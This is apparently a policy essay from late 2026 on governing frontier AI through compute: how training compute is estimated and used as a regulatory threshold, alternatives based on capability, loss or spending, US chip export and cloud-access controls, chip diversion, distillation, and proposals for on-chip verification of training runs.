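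Sceptics suspect that the warnings are good for business. Scientific American describes the view that Anthropic is drawing regulators' attention to the frontier while continuing to race towards it, and quotes Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who says the big companies are on a "hype train". The suspicion is most plausible when companies agree on a pace of development. Companies that slow down together keep their places in the market and can spend less on the race, much as a cartel would. A waiting period that covers only the leaders would instead give smaller rivals a chance to catch up. Thresholds that require expensive safety work are in between, because a newcomer would have to pay for that work just as it reached the frontier.

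Anthropic's voluntary measures require sacrifices. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 others following, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. But its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum it recommends for everyone. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

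The fear of losing to China limits every plan that applies to American companies alone. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A four-month delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead if Chinese developers kept their present speed. They might slow down too, since some of them learn from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and would protect it with tighter export controls on chips. Such a lead would leave time for the waiting periods now proposed, but not for the many years that Lifland considers necessary.

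Anthropic has offered to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same, according to The Decoder. Chinese companies are close behind, so the offer may mean little unless it includes them. The US and Chinese governments would then each need a way to check that the other's companies had slowed down, and most ideas for doing that depend on AI chips.

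## Counting training compute to decide who is regulated

Using chips to verify a slowdown is still mostly an idea, but lawmakers already use compute more simply, to decide which developers have to follow their rules. The EU and California both count the computation used to train a model, with thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For the neural networks behind today's language models, the standard estimate is

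*C* = 6*ND*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each piece of text), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so *N* can be much smaller than a model's total number of parameters.

The estimate comes from a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and several colleagues. For each token, the computer multiplies every active weight by a number and adds the result to a total, two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

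Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The run takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than half of California's 10²⁶.

An inspector could check this figure against the hardware. If the developer used 20,000 chips and each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run would have taken six million seconds, or about 69 days. Assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, it would have cost about $67 million.

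Running the finished model takes only the first two operations per weight, or about 2*N* FLOP per token. For this model that is 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so serving 6 × 10¹³ tokens uses as much compute as the training run. If customers use a trillion tokens a day, serving reaches that total in two months.

The formula covers one successful pass through the training text. It leaves out abandoned runs, experiments on smaller models and the compute used to generate training text with other models. It also leaves out the computation that relates distant parts of a long document to each other, which is usually a small part of the total but grows with the document's length.

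### What the thresholds count

| Rule | Threshold | What counts towards it | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | All training before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risks | In force |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training compute, with no list of stages | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
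| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | A report on each new model; also a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of AI research spending | "Training FLOP", not defined further | Testing, risk reports and outside evaluation | Proposal |

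New York's RAISE Act uses California's compute threshold. The European threshold is more flexible than the American ones because a company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

Nobody derived these numbers from evidence about danger. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above that figure are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

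What counts toward the total matters most for models close to the threshold. Suppose the developer of the invented model follows pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 2 × 10¹³ tokens of attempted solutions and learns from the ones that score well. If it processes all of them, the learning takes another 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵, just short of California's threshold. Writing the attempts takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ more, and including it brings the total to 1.12 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning, which is most naturally read to include writing the attempts. But the statute doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer who had an older model write the same text beforehand might argue that it doesn't count.

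Ball and Ramakrishnan list more questions of this kind. A training run often crashes and restarts from a saved copy, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. They would also have to decide whether to count experimental techniques that used a lot of compute and achieved nothing. If models learn continuously while customers use them, training can no longer be separated from use, and a model could cross a threshold just because many people use it. The hardest case is automated research, in which a model above the threshold might discover a better design that the developer then uses to train a stronger model below it.

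Legislators can answer all of these questions, but states may answer them differently, so one state's law could cover a model that another's does not, even if both set the same compute threshold. The answers also matter more than they used to. When the first thresholds appeared, people assumed that pre-training took about 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates of 10% to 20% for the later stages, and many observers expected that share to rise.

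### Why the same compute buys more ability

A compute threshold works as a stand-in for danger only if models trained with similar compute have similar abilities. But developers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less compute, and the gains compound quickly. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. In a little over two years, the compute required would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

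Some of the recent gains came from changing the kind of training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It beat other leading models at mathematics and programming. The much smaller o1-mini also beat many of them, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to such methods. The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning being the cause but does not prove it.

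Developers can also start from somebody else's work. *Beyond Training* cites four ways around a training threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and adds 10²⁴ to make it better at hacking. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute, so the firm apparently has no duties. In Europe, the Commission's guidance treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. These rules protect small businesses that customise models for harmless purposes, but also the firm in this example.

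A model can do more without extra training if it spends more compute on its answers. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The developer then pays more for every answer, which is expensive for a service with millions of customers but cheap for someone with a few valuable questions. A 10,000-token answer from the invented model takes 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a thousand attempts at the same question take 8 × 10¹⁸, about a six-millionth of its training compute. This works best where right answers are easy to recognise, as in hacking, where an attack either gets in or fails.

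### Most of this year's Claude models were below 10²⁶

Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to figures published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and also reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a fuller count of later training would not put the models over the threshold. These figures undercut what had been the usual reply to the objections above, that the strongest models would pass the threshold anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expected most leading models to pass it over the next few years, and worried more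 about laws covering too many companies.

Despite the statement, California's SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, because the law applies to a company once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the 10²⁶ threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's largest models, used more. If they did, Anthropic still needs a published safety framework. But SB 53 requires reports only for models above the threshold, so a Claude model that led the field on less compute would not need one. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A less forthcoming company could choose not to, and a company that kept all its models below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable they were.

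The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, and the gap would be more serious there because most of this year's Claude models would have gone on sale without the Energy Department's tests. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ probably still covers the leading ones, although "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could in principle mean less than 10²⁵.

Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which suggests how little outsiders know about it. Nesov, who works backwards from prices and chip performance, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models and now thinks several of them were below 10²⁶. Estimating is difficult partly because chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones. Nesov estimates that 8-bit arithmetic is about twice as fast on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times as fast on the new Rubin generation.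 SB 53 counts every operation equally, so a developer that switched to 8-bit training could pass the threshold much sooner on the same machines without producing a correspondingly better model.

Nesov also estimates that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and this year's improvements make training three times as effective, another developer with those improvements could match it with about 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a guess based on other guesses, but it would put a model of the class that the federal government pulled from the market in June right at California's threshold.

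### Using ability as the threshold

An alternative is to regulate models based on what they can do. Anthropic's framework leaves this option open because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a major purpose of regulating now is to learn which abilities are dangerous, so a law that applies only after people have identified them would come too late. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

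Scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law had set the threshold at 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above it, and Google would have had a strong incentive to hire experts to argue that it was below. A developer could also lower a model's score by putting less effort into preparing it for the test.

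Pretraining loss is a more precise measure. It shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and developers already track it closely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later.

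A limit on pretraining loss alone can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, so such a limit would have treated them alike, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The limit would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could look for better training methods while they waited.

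### Using money, or the whole company

Money is easier to audit than training compute. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. California and Anthropic combine financial and compute thresholds, which spares small companies but creates other gaps. Three hypothetical developers show how differently these rules can apply.

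| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | Michigan bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: the 4.8 × 10²⁵ model, $2 billion of AI revenue, $3 billion of AI research | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up: a 2 × 10²⁶ model, no revenue, $800 million of AI research | Covered | Must report on the model but needs no safety framework | Not covered | Covered |
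| Small firm: retrains a downloaded frontier model with 10²⁴ FLOP, for about $1.4 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The start-up's model used twenty times Anthropic's compute threshold, but investors fund the company and it has nothing to sell yet. SB 53 tests revenue from the previous calendar year, so the start-up could train, release and sell a model for months before it became a "large" developer. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would apply sooner, but not at $800 million. None of the rules covers the small firm.

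Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than a new test for who is regulated, and regulate the company as a whole. Their law would apply to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier AI companies. American law has long regulated banks and insurers as whole companies, because their risky products change faster than legislators can list them.

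Whether a law regulates individual models or whole companies affects what it can require as well as whom it covers. Some risks don't belong to any one model, such as a company failing to protect its algorithmic secrets or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Rules for the whole company could cover both. They would also have applied to OpenAI's research prototype in July, regardless of how much compute it used, and would apply to a model that an AI had designed to need little training compute.

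Leading companies would find it hard to stay below a spending threshold. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. At the rent assumed earlier, a 10²⁶ training run would cost about $139 million, or 1.4% of that. Anthropic could therefore keep every model below 10²⁶ without much change to its total spending. The $10 billion includes the cost of serving customers as well as research. But at that rate of spending, Anthropic would stay under a research spending limit of $1 billion a year only if research made up less than about 2.5% of the total.

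Companies can still dispute what counts as AI research spending, and they can spread that spending over subsidiaries and joint ventures. SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates for this reason, and a spending rule would need the same kind of clause. A more basic weakness is that companies that reach the frontier later can spend far less than the first to get there, by copying methods or imitating a leading model's answers, and they may take fewer precautions. Once a company is regulated, officials still have to choose which of its models to examine. A large developer has hundreds of experimental versions, and compute is one of the few ways to sort them before testing.

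### A first filter known before training

Unlike the alternative measures, training compute can be calculated before training starts, by multiplying the planned number of parameters by the planned number of tokens and then by six. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and annual revenue is known only after the year ends. The calculation also costs nothing, so compute is a sensible way to exclude the vast majority of AI models, which fall far below the threshold. *Beyond Training* similarly treats a compute threshold as a useful pre-screen that cannot regulate models by itself.

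How low to set the threshold depends on what happens to the models above it. If developers only have to fill in a form and run a short test, including a model unnecessarily does little harm, and the threshold can be low. If they need a licence or face months of delay, they have good reason to dispute every operation counted. A legislature could therefore require notice above 10²⁵ operations and use test results to decide which models face heavier duties. It could add a spending threshold to cover companies that keep each model small. This scheme would still miss a small firm that retrains a downloaded model, and only rules on releasing the original weights could address that case.

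Somebody also has to keep the threshold up to date, and the direction it should move depends on its purpose. To keep covering models above a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. To cover only the leading developers, it has to follow the amount of compute they use, which could rise or fall. California has chosen the second approach. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year so that they apply to models "at the frontier". Models with a dangerous ability could therefore fall outside the law once that ability became common, even though more people would then have it.

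The first review is due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's post. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the compute threshold takes a new law. It stopped considering submissions through its public form on 1 June, six months before Anthropic revealed how little compute its models had used.

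Compute does well on the first of these criteria and fairly well on the second. It does badly on the third as long as only the developer has an exact count. The companies that rent out the chips have records of how many a customer used and for how long, which officials could compare with the developer's records.

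## Controlling access to chips and cloud computing

California's compute threshold determines which developers must publish documents and file reports. Export controls are harsher because they can stop a company from getting the compute at all. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

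### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good point of control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is very concentrated.

Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a cluster of 20,000 needs 30 megawatts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses.

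Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold them and, unlike software, they cannot be copied. The computation they perform is quantifiable because an official can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time.

The supply chain is narrowest at the top:

| Step | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits (extreme ultraviolet lithography) | ASML, the only commercial supplier |
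| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC, well ahead of Samsung and Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, followed by AMD and by Google and Amazon, which design their own |
| Building servers | Many, including Dell and Supermicro |
| Renting out computing power | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, plus many smaller "neoclouds" |

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, many steps of the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

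These properties describe large clusters better than single chips. A chip fits in a suitcase, so it is much easier to hide than a data centre. Chips also pass from a few manufacturers to many resellers and data-centre owners, so knowing who makes them does little to show where they end up. Renting also weakens excludability, since a customer can use a chip on another continent without possessing it.

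### Who needs an export licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. Whoever ships the chips has to apply. American rules still apply once the chips are abroad, so a reseller in Singapore may need a US licence to pass them on.

The need for a licence can depend on the destination, the buyer or the use. A Chinese company could easily avoid restrictions based on destination alone by opening a subsidiary in Malaysia and buying chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) therefore also requires a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is. The bureau says this requirement has applied since 2023, and restated it on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the reminder was prompted by the question of whether Chinese AI companies had used foreign subsidiaries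 to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. The opportunity to do so had arisen a year earlier, when the government announced that it would not enforce a broader set of chip rules.

In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would deny licences for chips like Nvidia's H200, one generation older than Blackwell, and began to decide case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested there by a third party, and put in place customer checks and safeguards on remote access. The administration later approved very large sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described in Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026).

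### How diversion comes to light

Some chips reach China without a licence. Nash reports that federal investigators are examining whether sellers unlawfully rerouted them, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Investigators usually need a lead, which they can sometimes find in trade statistics.

China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends its exports. If a server made in Taiwan travels to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

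Part of that gap has innocent explanations, since trade figures from two countries rarely match and the category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The prices are stronger evidence. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers, and the average jumped in 2026. Licensed H200s are unlikely to explain this, since the January policy covers exports from the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

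They also estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips. The estimate relies on private data that outsiders cannot check, so it deserves less confidence than the customs figures. If it is even roughly right, enough chips have evaded export licensing to supply several frontier developers.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

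Until November, a Chinese company could rent export-controlled chips from a data centre abroad instead of smuggling them in. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

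The new rule narrows that exemption by regulating the hardware. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot safely avoid asking who will use the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement covers later changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers may need a licence before it rents them to Chinese companies.

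"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold is about 750 H100s. Multiplying by the number of bits avoids a problem with California's threshold, which counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both.

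The threshold is low compared with what frontier training needs. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 750 of them would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese developer could rent 700 chips at each of ten separate sites but could not network them to train one model, because the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unit. The developer could still use the separate sites for experiments and for serving customers.

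Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, as well as buyers with American headquarters if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

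Chinese companies can still get around the rule because they can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

A future administration could withdraw the November rule as easily as this one wrote it. Congress is about to put some limits into law. In July its members moved to add three export measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

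The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), published on 4 December. The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to check the location of exported chips. By 8 December the House defense bill contained all three, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Lawmakers had been working on the acts for months, but doubts about whether Nvidia's leaders had complied with export law led them to move faster after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

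### What a cloud provider can check

The November rule requires data-centre owners to identify their customers. Customers who rent chips by the thousand are few, each pays a great deal, and the provider usually negotiates a contract with them, so checking them is a different task from checking the millions of people who use a finished model.

The provider first identifies the customer. A name and a credit card are not enough, because the rule depends on the ultimate parent company. A shell company in Singapore may have a local director and a local bank account, so the provider would need to know who owns it and who is really paying. The provider could also check where the company's engineers log in from.

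The size of the job is easier to establish, because the provider bills for it. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁵ operations take about 290,000 chip-days (one chip-day is one chip rented for one day). A customer who rents 5,000 chips for two months exceeds that figure. The provider can calculate this without reading the customer's data. But chip-days give only the maximum computing a customer could have done. They do not show whether the customer trained one large model, ran many small experiments or served a product.

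Records and reports matter when a customer splits its work among cloud providers. If it rents 100,000 chip-days from each of three providers, none of them sees a run of 10²⁵ operations, but a government office that received all three reports could add them up. Splitting a single run this way is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but improvements in decentralised training are making it easier. Sastry and colleagues list reporting by cloud providers as an option. The American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, also sought reports on large jobs for foreign customers.

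A provider that finds a problem can refuse the customer or cut off access, but it may also refuse too many customers. Nvidia had said it would not sell to companies that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. According to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), some sellers told neoclouds within a week of the November rule that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. This is far stricter than the law, which allows rentals below the threshold, but a seller loses less by turning away a customer than by facing a federal investigation.

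### Chips in exchange for obeying safety rules

Governments could use the same powers to enforce safety rules on developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes allowing only companies that accept oversight of their training to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier model. A developer would notify the regulator of a planned training run, submit a risk assessment and let inspectors in. If it refused, it could not buy or rent more than a certain number of chips.

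This would be a much stronger sanction than California's fines, which are tiny compared with what a leading developer spends on compute. A company that could not get the next generation of chips would fall behind within a year or two. The regulator would only have to prove that the developer had not followed the procedure, not that a model was dangerous.

A regulator can more credibly threaten to refuse approval for a developer's next cluster than to take away chips already in use, because nobody depends on the new cluster yet. Developers already own or have long leases on a great many chips, and taking those away would also shut down services that millions of customers use. A regulator would hesitate to do that over a late risk assessment, and developers would know it.

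The United States would also need a new law, because export controls can stop Nvidia from selling to a buyer in Malaysia but do not apply when it sells to a developer in Texas. The tightest controls on chips therefore do not cover the most capable American models.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests extending the bargain to countries through a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. The paper predicts that institutions like these will take years or decades to build.

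The US government came close to a version of this in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled chips worldwide and the weights of some closed models. It was meant partly to give access to companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. After protests from industry and allies, the next administration never enforced it. The November rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

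### What Chinese developers stand to lose

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in a November Business Times article, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In early December, the latest Kimi was about three months behind the best closed models. If every new Kimi starts three months behind, Moonshot's lag just before the next release would be nine months with a release every six months and fifteen months with a release every year.

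This is one company's forecast, and a developer that wants help from Beijing has some reason to sound worried. But prices also suggest that the controls are hurting Chinese companies. On 9 November, before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that black-market prices for racks of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. In late November, by contrast, the price of renting a B300 was down about 7% in a month, and thousands of B300s had gone up for sale, many of them had been meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. If Chinese companies could easily get around the controls, they would not be paying so much more while others paid less.

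SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China but keep running models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its findings, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would fit the rule's threshold, since a company can spread customers' queries over many small data centres much more easily than a training run.

A developer can recover some of the lost ability through distillation, which means training a student model on a stronger teacher model's answers and any reasoning it shows. The developer then benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it.

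Distillation needs very little compute. Suppose a developer has a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters that took 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and collects a billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. Training on them once takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, one twenty-thousandth of the original training. A hundred H100s, well below the November threshold, could do it in 17 hours.

Chips still matter when a developer uses distillation to copy another model. The student model must already be capable, and building it takes an ordinary training run. Narrow skills such as solving mathematics problems probably transfer better from a small set of answers than broad knowledge does. The developer also needs chips to serve its customers. Copying cannot begin until the teacher model is available, so a laboratory that relied on distillation alone would stay behind. Export controls on chips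 and limits on distillation therefore reinforce each other. However, the American developer, not a chip exporter, can detect distillation by looking for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions.

### Holding back a rival and making AI safer

AI safety is not the aim of the current chip controls, although people often defend them on that ground. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the goal as closing a way around existing restrictions and protecting national security. Testing its models does not change whether a developer needs a licence. Careful and reckless Chinese laboratories face the same restrictions, while a reckless American laboratory faces none. The third-party testing required for H200 sales also applies to the chips rather than to AI models.

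Slowing China's AI development could make AI safer indirectly, by protecting the lead that Amodei wants American developers to use for safety work. No export rule requires them to do so. With fewer chips, Chinese developers might also take longer to build dangerous models, leaving more time to prepare defences.

The aims of holding China back and preventing accidents can also conflict. Driving Chinese training runs out of Malaysia would serve the first aim if it led to fewer runs overall. But people worried about accidents might prefer the runs to stay, because the owner of a Malaysian data centre can count and report chip-days, and the Malaysian government can send inspectors. If the runs move to China, foreign regulators will see much less.

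Threatening to withhold the best chips gives China no reason to accept inspections under a safety agreement if it cannot get those chips however its developers behave. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits on both sides, but lawmakers would have to accept that the controls were negotiable. A statutory ban like the one in the AI Overwatch Act would make such an offer harder, at least for the ban's first 18 months.

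### What the controls cost

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Not all of that is lost to the world economy, or even to Nvidia, because chips are scarce and Asian data centres are already looking for American customers. Their owners are worse off, because many borrowed money based on Chinese contracts. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks have paused loans for such projects.

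Controls also give a lot of power to whoever grants the licences. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could concentrate power. The November rule lets officials in Washington decide which companies in Singapore or Brazil may buy advanced chips, and they could use that discretion to reward political friends. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, using controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance, regularly reviewing which technologies to control, and adding procedural safeguards. The November rule follows the first recommendation reasonably well, since 750 H100s are far more than a university department or an ordinary business usually needs. It does worse on procedure, because it took effect three days after the government made it public, and the public can comment only afterwards, until 19 January 2027.

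The largest long-term drawback of export controls may be that they speed up chip development in China. When Chinese companies cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips, domestic designers such as Huawei gain customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and the government has more reason to subsidise them. Selling China slightly older chips reduces that incentive but immediately increases its computing power. Restricting the machines that make chips, as the Match Act would, targets the part of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers, but it needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML is based. If China eventually makes enough good chips of its own, the United States will lose its leverage, including any chance of trading chips for inspections.

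## Checks built into chips and data centres

Trading chips for inspections would work only if inspectors could find out how the chips had been used. From outside, a forbidden training run looks like a permitted one, because both need the same hardware and differ only in code and data, which companies guard as trade secrets and governments may classify. Inspectors therefore have to rule out a forbidden run without seeing the code, the data or the finished model.

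Inspectors also have to allow for cheating. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes an opponent that will break the rules only if it can still appear to obey them. Such an opponent lets inspectors in but hides some chips or hands over false records. To deter it, a check must make discovery likely but need not make cheating impossible.

### Shavit's design of 2023

Shavit's proposal, which nobody has built in full, fits together as follows:

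1. The firmware (software built into the chip) freezes each chip at random moments and copies the piece of the model in its memory. It then computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that in practice only the same data can produce, and stores it where the chip's owner cannot change it. If the moments were predictable, the owner could load a harmless model just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model saved along the way, called checkpoints.
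3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to it.
4. To test a transcript, the inspectors re-run a few stretches of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, and compare the results. They do this on a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the data stays secret.
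5. Programs on the same computers check whether the run obeyed the rules, such as a limit on total compute or on a model's test scores.

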